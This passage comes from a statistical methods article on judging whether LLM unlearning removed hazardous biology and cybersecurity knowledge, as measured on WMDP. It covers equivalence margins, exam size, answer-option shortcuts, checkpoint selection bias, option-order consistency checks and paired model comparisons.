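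Scaling the margin to the model's original gap above chance prevents a model from passing without any unlearning. On the cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25%, a model that scored 28.2% before unlearning would already pass with a fixed 5-point margin. With a margin of 20% of the original gap, it would have to score within about 0.6 points of chance.

The table shows how the approach changes the verdict on RMU's six scores. The fourth column is the smallest passing margin divided by the original advantage, with the original score treated as exact.

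| Checkpoint | Score before RMU | Smallest passing margin | Share of original advantage | Known questions at that margin (nearest 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 63.7% | 8.4 points | 22% | 140 |
| Yi-34B, biology | 75.3% | 7.9 points | 16% | 130 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 74.8% | 11.3 points | 23% | 190 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 4.9 points | 26% | 130 |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 49.7% | 5.7 points | 23% | 150 |
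| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 52.0% | 7.5 points | 28% | 200 |

At a fixed margin of 5 points, only Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity passes. At 20% of the original advantage, only Yi-34B on biology does.

The fraction is a good measure of how well a method worked because it shows how much of the detectable knowledge the method removed. It is a worse measure of safety because it lets a more knowledgeable model keep more. A 20% margin allows Yi-34B to know about 171 biology answers after unlearning but Zephyr-7B only about 131, even though Yi-34B would then give a user more help.

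### Setting the margin by noise

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* uses a 5-point margin, based partly on the variation of about 3 to 4 points between runs on CIFAR-10. Habbati and colleagues argue that a difference inside the margin can't be distinguished from noise.

The objection is that measurement noise doesn't determine how much remaining knowledge is acceptable. A bathroom scale that is only accurate to 5 kg doesn't make 5 kg a negligible weight. A margin based on noise also favors unstable methods, since a method whose WMDP scores varied by 10 points between runs would be allowed to score 10 points above chance.

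Averaging reduces noise, so the margin depends on which figure a team looks at. Habbati and colleagues report that the unlearned models' ten-class averages had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.2 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 to 5.4 points on CIFAR-100. A margin based on noise alone would be very different for the two datasets, but the paper uses 5 points for both.

The paper's second defence of the margin is that 5 points is "below any difference meaningful to an attacker". This claim about harm would justify the margin if it were true, but the passage that sets the margin offers no evidence for it. The claim is plausible on CIFAR-10, because an attacker who can already recover about 93% of the forgotten images probably doesn't care much about another 5 points. It doesn't carry over to an exam score near 25%, where 5 points can separate a model with no knowledge of the material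 from one that retains 85 answers.

The CIFAR-10 result doesn't depend much on this debate, because it would have passed a stricter test. Based on their differences and p-values, all three comparisons would have passed with a margin of about 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the comparison between SalUn and no restriction would have needed a margin of a little over 8 points to pass.

Noise can still help set a lower limit on the margin. If models that never saw the material differ from one another by 2 points, it makes little sense to require an unlearned model to come closer than that to any one of them. This limit depends on the variation between the comparison models, not between runs of the unlearning method. For the retrained models on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the ten-class average was only 0.1 points, so the limit would be far below 5 points.

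### Why the margin has to come first

The smallest margin at which a model passes the test is a valid upper limit on its distance from chance, in that the true distance exceeds it at most 5% of the time. A team can therefore legitimately report "within 8.4 points of chance" after seeing the data. Choosing a 10-point margin after seeing a score of 31.2% is likewise not a statistical error in the narrow sense.

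If the team already knows that it needs a margin of at least 8.4 points, its judgement that 10 points is negligible is no longer independent of the result. The same team might have called 10 points far too wide if the score had been 26%. Fixing the margin in advance, ideally in a dated public document, makes it possible for the model to fail the test.

*Replication of null results* calls margins chosen after the fact controversial and recommends preregistering them, but it also demonstrates a useful fallback, which is to test a range of margins. It re-examines attempts to replicate findings of no effect, including 15 from a cancer biology project that had counted 11 as successes because the results were not significant. With equivalence tests, the success rate stays below 50% for every margin up to 1 on the paper's scale, and matching the original 11 would take a margin above 2, which the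 paper considers unrealistic. Every reasonable margin therefore leads to the same conclusion.

*Vocabulary Learning During Reading* openly labels its equivalence test as an afterthought. It took the margin from the low end of an estimate in an earlier review of similar experiments. It also reports the smallest effect that its data could rule out, which lets readers apply a stricter standard.

Readers can do the same for an unlearning paper that states no margin, as long as it gives the score and the number of questions. They can decide what known share they would tolerate, multiply it by 0.75 to get a margin, and compare that with the smallest passing margin. If they would tolerate a known share of 12%, the margin is 9 points and five of RMU's six scores pass, but if they would tolerate only 5%, the margin is 3.75 points and none pass.

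## How the number and choice of questions change the verdict

Once a team has settled on a margin, it can work out how many questions it needs before it runs the exam. The formula appears in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the manual page for a common statistics program, which takes it from a textbook by Chow, Shao and Wang. For a margin around 25%, it is

n = p(1 − p) × [ (z₁ + z₂) / (d − |p − 0.25|) ]²

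where n is the number of questions, p is the model's true accuracy and d is the margin. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, the value that leaves 10% in one tail of the normal curve. A model at exactly 25% can fail by scoring too high or too low, so each side gets half of the 20% failure rate.

With a margin of 5 points and a true accuracy of 25%, this gives 0.1875 × (2.926/0.05)², or about 640 questions. Halving the margin quadruples that number. Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, gives the same formula with R code. Readers can change the inputs to check the third column below.

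| Margin | Known share at the upper edge | Questions needed if true accuracy is 25% | Questions needed if true accuracy is 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 13.3% | 160 | 180 |
| 5 points | 6.7% | 640 | 800 |
| 3 points | 4.0% | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 2.7% | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The last column is for a model that retains 1.3% of the answers and guesses on the rest. Its numbers come from calculating the power directly, because the formula overestimates how many questions are needed when a model is closer to one edge of the margin than the other. SAS also uses the formula only as a first guess and then searches for the right number. At a margin of 2 points, one point of leftover accuracy triples the number of questions needed. Few unlearned models will have a true accuracy of exactly 25%, so the third column is best treated as a minimum. Clustered questions raise all of these numbers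 further.

Most teams don't write their own exam, and for them the useful calculation runs the other way. Solving for the margin at a true accuracy of 25% gives

d ≈ 1.267/√n

| Exam | Questions | Margin with 80% power | Known share at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exam | 100 | 12.7 points | 16.9% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 6.3 points | 8.4% |
| WMDP biology, reduced set | 868 | 4.3 points | 5.7% |
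| WMDP biology, full set | 1,273 | 3.6 points | 4.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 2.8 points | 3.8% |

These figures are for planning and assume that the model really is at chance. By luck, its score can still pass at a narrower margin or fail at a wider one.

The power of the exact test is the probability that the number of correct answers falls within a fixed range. With a 5-point margin, the range for the full biology set is 279 to 354, and a model at chance passes about 99% of the time. For chemistry, the range is only 96 to 106, so even a model with perfect unlearning would fail slightly more than half the time.

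Some recent papers use far fewer questions. *RepSelect* (2026) filters WMDP down to the 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions that best suit targeted unlearning, and evaluates on about half of each, 95 and 149. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses subsets of 144 and 203 questions. If these papers scored the top letter, subsets of these sizes would support margins of 9 to 13 points.

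Both papers instead score the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can recover much of the lost precision. If that probability had a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, as in the earlier illustration, 144 questions would support a margin of about 2.4 points. As before, the drawback is that a model can give the correct letters a low average probability and still rank them first.

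### When an ignorant model scores more than 25%

All of these calculations centre the margin on 25%, which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* and many other papers justify as the result of random guessing. But a model that lacks the knowledge doesn't have to guess at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right (about 586 of 1,273).

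They also gave three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, about three months before WMDP came out.

All three models answered 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the exam. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have all been right on only about 179. The models were evidently using the same cues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 questions shortcut-exploitable, and removing them leaves the reduced set of 868.

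The effect on scores is large. The next table compares the model trained on ordinary data with one of the filtered models, the "weak-filter" model. Neither model went through unlearning.

| Questions | Number | Ordinary model | Weak-filter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% |
| Shortcut questions | 405 | 73.33% | 56.79% |
| Remaining questions | 868 | 43.20% | 33.87% |

(The paper also has a strong-filter model, but its scores don't add up. Its results on the two subsets imply 500 correct answers, while its overall score implies 508.)

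The weak-filter model is about as close as anyone has come to a model that never saw the material, yet it clearly fails an equivalence test around 25%. To pass, it would need a margin of about 18 points on the full set and 11.5 on the reduced one. Some hazardous documents may have slipped through the filter. The keyword list used to screen the first and longest stage of training caught 98% of the relevant papers in a test, but web pages are more varied than papers. Still, the remaining documents probably don't explain most of the 16-point gap above 25%, since always choosing the longest answer scores higher than the model does.

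After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 31.2%, which is 10 points lower than the weak-filter model's score on the same questions, although Zephyr knew more to begin with. A model that had lost only the hazardous material should still be able to spot a suspiciously long answer or rule out an implausible one. If it can't, unlearning has probably also disrupted how the model handles biology questions in general.

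A test centred on 25% can fail a model that is ignorant and pass one that is merely impaired. O'Brien and colleagues have some evidence for this from circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text. Their circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, but they also tended to get questions wrong when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models handled those questions well.

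### Is the reduced set better?

Dropping the 405 questions helps, but it doesn't fully separate test-taking tricks from knowledge, because a model can also pick the right option without the question if it knows which statement is true. In one of the paper's examples, the options are four claims about what an influenza enzyme does. A student who knows that influenza is an RNA virus that doesn't insert itself into human DNA could reject two of them.

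If the models answered the 405 questions purely from cues such as length, filtering the training data should have barely changed their accuracy on those questions. Instead, accuracy fell by 16.5 points, compared with 9.3 on the remaining questions. Removing the 405 questions therefore makes the exam worse at detecting knowledge.

The remaining 868 questions still contain some cues. The published percentages imply that Llama 3.3 got about 33.5% of them right when shown only the options, Llama 4 Scout 28.7% and OLMo 2 26.8%. These figures are probably a little low as estimates for a new model, because the selection removed the questions on which all three did well. The reference score for an ignorant model on this set seems to be between 25% and the mid-30s, depending on how well the model exploits cues in the options.

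The verdict also depends on the model's practice with multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the weak-filter model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, again filtered for biology, its score on the reduced set rose from 33.87% to 35.83%. This gain of 1.96 percentage points is small, but as large as the narrowest margin in the first table.

A change of reference also changes the known share. If an ignorant model scores g instead of 25%, the formula becomes

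k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g).

The ordinary model has learned about 24% of the answers in the reduced set if g is 25%, but only about 14% if g is 33.87%, the weak-filter model's score. The 14% estimate is more credible if the weak-filter model retained none of the material, but too low if it retained some.

Another approach is to give the model only the question, without the options. The evaluation software calculates how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation, adjusts for answer length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 1,076 biology questions, after excluding 197 that make no sense without the options (such as those with "both A and C" as an answer).

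On this version, the weak-filter model scored 26.77%, with a 90% interval from 24.6% to 29.0%, so it passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Here 25% looks like a reasonable reference, but this version is worse at detecting knowledge. The ordinary model scored only 36.34% on it, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.43% on the usual exam to 46.28%. A score that starts at 36% doesn't need to fall far to reach chance, so a pass on this version is weaker evidence of unlearning than a pass on the usual exam.

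A team that lacks the resources to train a comparison model can still run its original and unlearned models on the answer options alone. If the original model scores 50% without seeing the questions, a team that calls the unlearned model ignorant because it scores 25% needs to explain why it scores lower than the original model does without the questions. If the unlearned model does no better with the questions than without them, that is some evidence that it isn't using biology knowledge to connect the questions to the answers, even if both scores are well above 25%.

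### What an average can hide

Even with the right reference, a score near chance can hide a topic that the model remembers well. Suppose a model answers 100 of the 1,273 biology questions with 60% accuracy because they all concern one topic that unlearning missed, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

(100 × 0.60 + 1,173 × 0.25) / 1,273 ≈ 27.7%.

That is about 353 correct answers, which passes an equivalence test with a 5-point margin (p-value about 0.04). Because scores vary by chance, the model would pass only slightly more than half the time. Still, a test that catches the model only about half the time is poor protection when the model knows nearly half of the answers on a topic.

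The overall test depends on how many questions the model answers correctly beyond the number expected from guessing. A model at chance is expected to get 318 right, and the window ends at 354, so a model can get about 36 more right and stay within it. The model in the example gets 35 more. Knowing every answer on a 48-question topic would have added about as many, 36, because the model would have guessed 12 of those correctly anyway.

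Small topics barely affect the overall score. A model that answered all 20 of WMDP's reconnaissance questions correctly and guessed on the other 1,967 cybersecurity questions would have an expected score of 25.75% and would pass a 5-point test more than 99% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to test each topic separately. In the example, 60 correct answers out of 100 is eight standard errors above chance, so a test on that topic would find the problem. Knowledge that is spread more thinly is harder to find. Li and colleagues divide the biology questions into six topics, including 233 questions on pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more harmful, and 228 on dual-use virology. With 228 questions, an equivalence test with 80% power needs a margin of at least about 8.4 points. With the 135 questions on expanding access to pathogens, it needs about 11 points. For the 20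 reconnaissance questions, the formula gives a margin of 28 points, which would allow accuracies below zero, so no useful equivalence test exists for that topic.

### Several tests at once

If a team tests six topics instead of one, whether it should correct for multiple tests depends on what it wants to claim.

Suppose a team claims that all six topics are within the margin only if each passes its own equivalence test at the 5% level. The team needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that TOST can run both of its one-sided tests at 5%. If the claim is false, at least one topic is outside the margin, and that topic passes its own test at most 5% of the time.

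Requiring every topic to pass its own test reduces power. If all six topics are truly at chance and each test has 80% power, the probability that all six pass is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, assuming independent results. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 96% power. With a 5-point margin, this takes about 1,050 questions per topic, or 6,300 in total, almost ten times as many as a single test on the overall score needs. If WMDP's biology questions were split evenly among the six topics, they would support an all-topics claim only at a margin of about 11 points.

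Nobody is likely to write 6,300 expert questions for one benchmark, so a reasonable compromise might be a narrow margin for the overall score and a wider one for each topic, with both fixed in advance. With a topic margin of 11 points, the model with 60% accuracy on one topic would still fail the test.

A correction is necessary if the team tests every topic and then announces the ones that passed. If twelve topics all have true accuracies right at the edge of the margin, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the twelve topics would have to pass at about the 0.4% level.

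A team that runs difference tests is looking for leftover knowledge, so a significant result is evidence that unlearning was incomplete. Even if the model were at chance on every topic, six tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so the usual advice would be to correct for multiple tests. But the correction also makes real knowledge harder to detect. Suppose the model's true accuracy on the 228 virology questions is 32%, a known share of about 9%. An uncorrected z test detects this about 69% of the time, compared with about 41% after a Bonferroni correction for six topics.

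A stricter correction therefore makes it easier to report that no topic differed significantly from chance, just as a shorter exam does.

Testing each topic separately can also miss remaining knowledge that is spread across topics. If unlearning left the model's knowledge of one virus intact, and questions on that virus are scattered over all six topics, each topic's score may rise by only a point or two.

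### Picking the best of many checkpoints

A team that publishes the lowest-scoring of several checkpoints will, on average, understate that checkpoint's accuracy by a predictable amount. Suppose 20 checkpoints have the same true accuracy and each answers 1,273 questions. If the errors are independent, the lowest score is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true accuracy. The standard error is 1.21 points, so the published score is about 2.3 points too low.

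The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from about 1.4 points for the lowest of 5 to 3.0 points for the lowest of 100. The effect on an equivalence test is larger. If all 20 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 30%, each has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing with a 5-point margin, but the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the checkpoints all answer the same questions. If the exam happens to contain many questions that this family of models finds hard, every score is too low by a similar amount, and this shared luck plays no part in which checkpoint comes out lowest. With a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two checkpoints, the bias becomes

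1.87 × SE × √(1 − ρ).

If two checkpoints' results on the same questions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.7. A team can estimate ρ from its own results by checking how often the two checkpoints get the same questions right. The correlation is probably high between checkpoints that differ only in a small adjustment to one setting, and lower between checkpoints that use different methods.

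The bias is also smaller when the checkpoints differ in true accuracy, because the lowest score is then partly due to lower true accuracy. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors are independent, the bias for the lowest of 20 scores is about 1.2 points.

Tuning is a normal part of this research and isn't wrong in itself. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), for instance, tries several values of one setting on TOFU and keeps the one that performs best. The bias arises if the same questions are used to choose the value and to compute the final score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses different values of a setting called K for biology and cybersecurity, but it also reports results for the other values it tried, so readers can see how many there were and how much the choice mattered.

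One solution is a Bonferroni correction for the number of checkpoints, which works however correlated the checkpoints are. With 20 checkpoints, the chosen one has to pass at the 0.25% level. For a 5-point margin on the biology set, this lowers the highest passing score from 27.8% to about 26.3%. The correction requires an accurate count, though, and teams may not keep track of every run they abandoned.

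A cleaner approach is to choose a checkpoint using some of the questions and then test it once on a held-out set containing the rest. Any luck that helped the checkpoint get chosen doesn't carry over to new questions, so the selection bias disappears, however many checkpoints the team tried. Splitting the biology questions in half leaves 637 for the final test, which supports a margin of 5.0 points instead of 3.6. Questions from the same source should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise some of the luck carries over.

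"Held out" can mean that the questions were kept out of the unlearning step or only out of a later attack. In *RepSelect*, an attacker retrains the model on paraphrases of half the questions, and the other half is used to test whether knowledge the attacker didn't supply comes back. This is a sensible test of the attack, but the unlearning step trains on paraphrases of all the questions, including the evaluation half. The scores therefore can't show whether the method removes related knowledge that it never trained on. Li and colleagues kept their questions away from RMU so that they could test this.

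Choosing the questions can bias a score, just as choosing the checkpoint can. The weak-filter model scores 7 points lower on the reduced biology set than on the full one, and many unlearned models would probably show some drop too. A team that ran both versions and reported only the lower score would have an advantage over a team that chose its version beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using three other models to decide which questions to drop, so their own models' lucky and unlucky answers did not affect the selection.

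## Checking individual questions across reruns and option orders

A model can score 25% overall even if it always answers a tenth of the questions correctly, because it may consistently avoid the correct option on others. Suppose it always answers 127 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, never picks the correct option on 382 and guesses on the remaining 764. The guesses add 191 correct answers on average, for a total of 318, which is also the average for pure guessing. A longer exam would not help a test of the overall score detect this, because the expected score would still be 25%.

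Asking each question several times can reveal the 127 answers, because this model gets the same 127 questions right every time, while a guesser would get different ones right each time. Per-item consistency measures how often a model gives the same correct answer to a single question. How to interpret it depends on what changes between attempts.

### Rerunning the same exam

Under WMDP's standard scoring, only rounding changes between reruns. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable next piece of text, on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs sometimes differed because rounding errors could swap the two most probable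 candidates. Using 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less, made the outputs much more consistent. Users of hosted models may not control any of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the main cause of differences in hosted models is batching. The server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the rounding.

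Rounding can change a multiple-choice answer only when the top two letters are nearly tied, whereas in a long written answer one swapped word can change everything that follows. Near-ties may be more common in an unlearned model if it gives all four letters similar scores. The evaluator can find them in a single run by looking at the gap between the top two scores, so a rerun adds almost no information. The hardware and precision are still worth reporting when a paper publishes its answers question by question, since *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) lists records of individual examples among the things numerical differences can affect.

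Reruns are more informative when the software draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities, because they then measure how random the answers are. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of reruns cuts it by more than two thirds.

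An evaluator who can see the letter probabilities doesn't need to sample. If the model puts 40% on the correct letter, the chance that four draws are all correct is 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6%. Sampled reruns are mainly useful when the model writes out its answer, as in the Inspect Evals version of WMDP, because the probability of each final answer is then hard to calculate.

Neither kind of rerun can distinguish knowledge from a habit such as always answering D. A model with that habit gets about 318 biology questions right, and they are the same questions on every rerun.

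### Changing the order of the options

The evaluator has to reorder the options to find out whether the model responds to an option's content or to its letter. The simplest design uses four cyclic orders. It starts with the original order, and each later order moves every option one place along from the previous order, with the last option going to the front. Each option therefore appears once at each letter. A model that can identify the correct option will choose it in all four orders, while a model that always answers D will choose a different option each time.

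Some questions need editing before their options are reordered, because an option such as "both A and C" becomes wrong or meaningless when the letters move. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 78 questions in their MMLU sample with options that refer to the others, such as "all of the above". Such an option was the correct answer in 41 of these questions, and in 37 of those 41 it came last, where it reads most naturally.

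Hanna and Feng asked four ordinary models 1,140 MMLU questions, with the answer options in every cyclic order. The last column shows how often a model did not choose the same option in every order.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

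Even models that have not been through unlearning often change their answers when the options are reordered. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer in every order on only 45.3% of the questions. By the known-share formula, its accuracy corresponds to knowing 45.5% of the answers. Some of its consistent answers were presumably wrong, so it must have known some answers that it gave in only some of the orders. A check that counts only questions answered correctly in every order will therefore miss some knowledge.

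The order of the options can also hide knowledge across a whole exam. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, studied small models whose weights were stored in fewer bits, which saves memory but damages the model. They used 1,200 questions from four general benchmarks and scored the top letter, as WMDP does. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy was 49.4% at the usual 16 bits and 25.4% at 3 bits, where it answered A 87% of the time. So a model could score at chance because it nearly always picks one letter, at least after this kind of damage.

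The 4-bit version is more worrying for anyone who relies on a low score. It answered A 78% of the time and was 35.1% accurate. When Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probability over the four orders and took the highest as the model's answer, accuracy rose to 47.8%. Each option appears at A once, so the preference for A helps all four equally and cancels out. One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit model answered A in all four orders, so it chose the flashlights and batteries only once, but their average probability was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the runner-up.

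An unlearning method that only created a strong preference for one letter would also push the score towards 25%. The four-order average would reveal this, but it requires running the exam four times. On the 3-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, averaging raised accuracy only to 26.0%, so there was little left to recover. A larger 3-bit model, which also preferred A, scored 28.0% with averaging (95% interval: 26.1% to 30.0%), so it probably still had some knowledge.

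Another way to measure a letter preference is to put the correct answer at the same letter on every question, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does with MMLU. A model that always answers A would score 100% when the correct answers are all at A and 0% when they are all at D. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the accuracy of the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B varied by 76 percentage points with the position of the correct answer, and the accuracy of the 16-bit version varied by 28 points.

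Using four cyclic shifts doesn't remove every order effect, because the options keep the same neighbours except where the list wraps around. Khan and colleagues also ran the four cyclic shifts of the reversed list. Even when they averaged within each set of four, the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B's answers differed between the two sets on 19% of the questions.

Results for individual questions may not carry over to a compressed version of the model. Each question's sensitivity to option order correlated at 0.95 between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions, but at only 0.20 between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B. A team that releases a compressed version of an unlearned model should therefore run these checks on that version.

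### Counting correct answers over four orders

The evaluator can learn more by counting how many times the model gets each question right. If it guesses independently in each order, the probability of j correct answers out of four is

P(j) = C(4, j) × 0.25ʲ × 0.75⁴⁻ʲ

which gives 0.316, 0.422, 0.211, 0.047 and 0.004 for j from 0 to 4. The last figure is 1 in 256, so a guesser should get about 5 of the 1,273 biology questions right all four times.

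The table gives the expected number of questions, rounded to whole numbers, for four kinds of model. All four have an expected accuracy of 25%.

| Model | 0 right | 1 right | 2 right | 3 right | 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently in each order | 403 | 537 | 269 | 60 | 5 |
| Always picks the same letter | 0 | 1,273 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows 127 answers, avoids 382, guesses on 764 | 624 | 322 | 161 | 36 | 130 |
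| Has stable preferences unrelated to the answers | 955 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 318 |

A model that always picks one letter is easy to recognise because it answers each question correctly exactly once, when the correct option is at that letter. A common summary, the share of pairs of orders in which the selected option changes, can fail to distinguish this model from one that guesses. When Khan and colleagues compared an order from the first set with one from the reversed set, the expected share under independent guessing was 75%. The share was also 75% for the 3-bit Qwen3-0.6B, which nearly always answered A.

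In the third row, the 127 known answers far exceed the 5 questions that a guesser would be expected to get right every time. Counting the questions answered correctly every time can detect much smaller amounts of knowledge than the overall score can. A model that guessed independently would have only about a 3% chance of answering 10 or more questions correctly all four times. A model that knew just 10 answers and guessed independently on the rest would always reach that number, although its expected accuracy would be 25.6%.

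The counts could also help explain RMU's 31.2% on biology. As the known-share formula showed, that score could come from knowing about 105 answers or from ruling out one wrong option on about 950 questions. If the model knew 105 answers and guessed on the rest, it should get about 110 questions right in all four orders. If it instead ruled out one option and made a new guess among the other three in each order, it should get only about 13 right in all four.

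But all of this assumes that the model guesses independently in each order. A model that can rule out one option might always pick the same one of the remaining three. It would then be right all four times on about a third of those 950 questions, far more than if it could answer 105 questions without guessing.

### Stable answers that are no better than guesses

The model in the last row of the table has the most questions with four correct answers, even though it has none of the tested knowledge. It picks the same option wherever that option appears, perhaps because the option contains certain familiar words, and its pick is correct by chance on a quarter of the questions. Consistency across option orders is therefore not enough to show knowledge.

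Hanna and Feng tested a procedure in which the model wrote an answer without seeing the options, and software then picked the option whose text was most similar. The order of the options can't affect this choice, so the answer never changed. But accuracy fell sharply, because the software often couldn't match the written answer to the right option.

What would suggest knowledge is that the model's stable choices are correct more than a quarter of the time. Let S be the number of questions on which the model picks the same option in all four orders, and let C be the number of those on which that option is correct. If the choices are unrelated to the answers, C should be about S/4, and the test statistic is

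z = (C − S/4) / √(S × 0.25 × 0.75)

Suppose the model makes stable choices on 400 questions and 130 of them are correct. The number expected by chance is 100 and the standard error is √75, or 8.7, so z is 3.5 and the choices are very unlikely to be uninformed. With 104 correct, z would be 0.5. The overall accuracy could be 25% in both cases, depending on the other 873 questions. When few questions have stable choices, the exact binomial probability is safer than z.

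For the model that knows 127 answers, S should be about 153, because it would also pick the same option all four times by luck on about 26 other questions. About 130 of the 153 stable choices would be correct, which is 85% and gives a z of 17. A pure guesser would make a stable choice on only about 20 questions and get 5 of them right.

A low z here, like any other non-significant result, does not show that the stable choices are uninformed. That claim needs an equivalence test. With 400 stable choices, the test has 80% power at a margin of 6.3 points, equivalent to about 34 known answers. At the same power, the margin for the overall score on all 1,273 questions, in one order, is equivalent to about 60. The stable-choice test is more precise because it leaves out questions on which the model was only guessing. This advantage depends on the known answers being stable, and Llama-3.1-8B's results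 suggest that some would not be.

As with the overall score, 25% may be too low a baseline on WMDP. A model that always chose the longest option would pick the same option in every order and get a z of 17 on the biology questions. The evaluator can again compare the model's results with an options-only run, as long as both use the same four orders.

Avoidance can also cause the test to miss retained knowledge. Suppose a model knows 100 answers and, on each of another 300 questions, avoids the correct option by always choosing one particular wrong option. Exactly a quarter of its 400 stable choices are then correct. The evaluator can check for avoidance by counting the questions on which the correct option has the lowest average probability over the four orders. An uninformed model should rank the correct option last on about 318 of the 1,273 questions. The model that knows 127 answers and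 avoids 382 would rank it last on about 573, if it avoids correct options by giving them the lowest probability.

### Why four orders don't give 5,092 independent answers

Running 1,273 questions in four option orders produces 5,092 answers. The four answers to each question form a cluster, because a model that retains the knowledge a question tests tends to answer it correctly in every order. The standard error at an accuracy of 25% would be 0.61 percentage points only if all 5,092 answers were independent.

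The design effect measures how much this matters. It is the factor by which the variance differs from that of the same number of independent answers:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between two answers to the same question, each scored as right or wrong. (The correction for questions that share a source document has the same form.) Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

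| Model | r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses independently in each order | 0 | 1 | 5,092 | 0.61 points |
| In between | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2,037 | 0.96 points |
| Picks the same option in every order | 1 | 4 | 1,273 | 1.21 points |

When r is 0.5, the extra orders narrow the margin that an equivalence test can support with 80% power from 3.6 points to 2.8. When r is 1, the three extra runs add no precision.

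The correlation can also be negative. A model that always picks the same letter answers each question correctly in exactly one of the four orders, which gives an r of −1/3 and a design effect of zero. Its average score over the four orders is exactly 25% on any set of four-option questions, so there is no sampling error. The design guarantees this score whether or not the model knows the material.

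Both effects appear in the intervals that Khan and colleagues report. They asked each model 1,200 questions in eight option orders, which gave 9,600 answers per model. If those answers had been independent, the 95% interval for the 16-bit Qwen3-0.6B would have been its score of 49.4% plus or minus about 1 point. The reported interval, 47.4% to 51.5%, is twice as wide, which implies an r of about 0.46 and an effective sample of roughly 2,300. For the 3-bit version, independent answers would have given 25.4% plus or minus 0.9 points. The reported interval is only about half as wide as that, as we would expect from a model that nearly always answers A.

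In practice nobody needs to estimate r, because resampling by question takes care of it:

1. Draw 1,273 questions at random from the exam, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all four answers to each drawn question together, and calculate the average score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval, or the middle 90% for an equivalence test.

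This is a bootstrap, and it also works for measures with no simple formula, such as the share of questions whose answer changes. Khan and colleagues use 1,000 resamples, and Hanna and Feng use 10,000. The unit to resample depends on where the dependence comes from. If several questions share a source, the evaluator should resample whole sources. Fernandez and colleagues resample blocks of trials for some tests in their browser experiments.

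### Comparing two models on the same questions

Question-level results also make it easier to compare models. Suppose one unlearned model gets 397 biology questions right, as RMU did, and another gets 360 right. A test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams gives a z of 1.6, which is not significant. But both models answered the same questions, and the results might look like this:

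| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 300 | 97 |
| First model wrong | 60 | 816 |

McNemar's test uses only the 157 questions on which exactly one model is right, known as the discordant pairs. The other 1,116 questions don't favour either model. If the models have the same true accuracy, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs in favour of one model and c in favour of the other,

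z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

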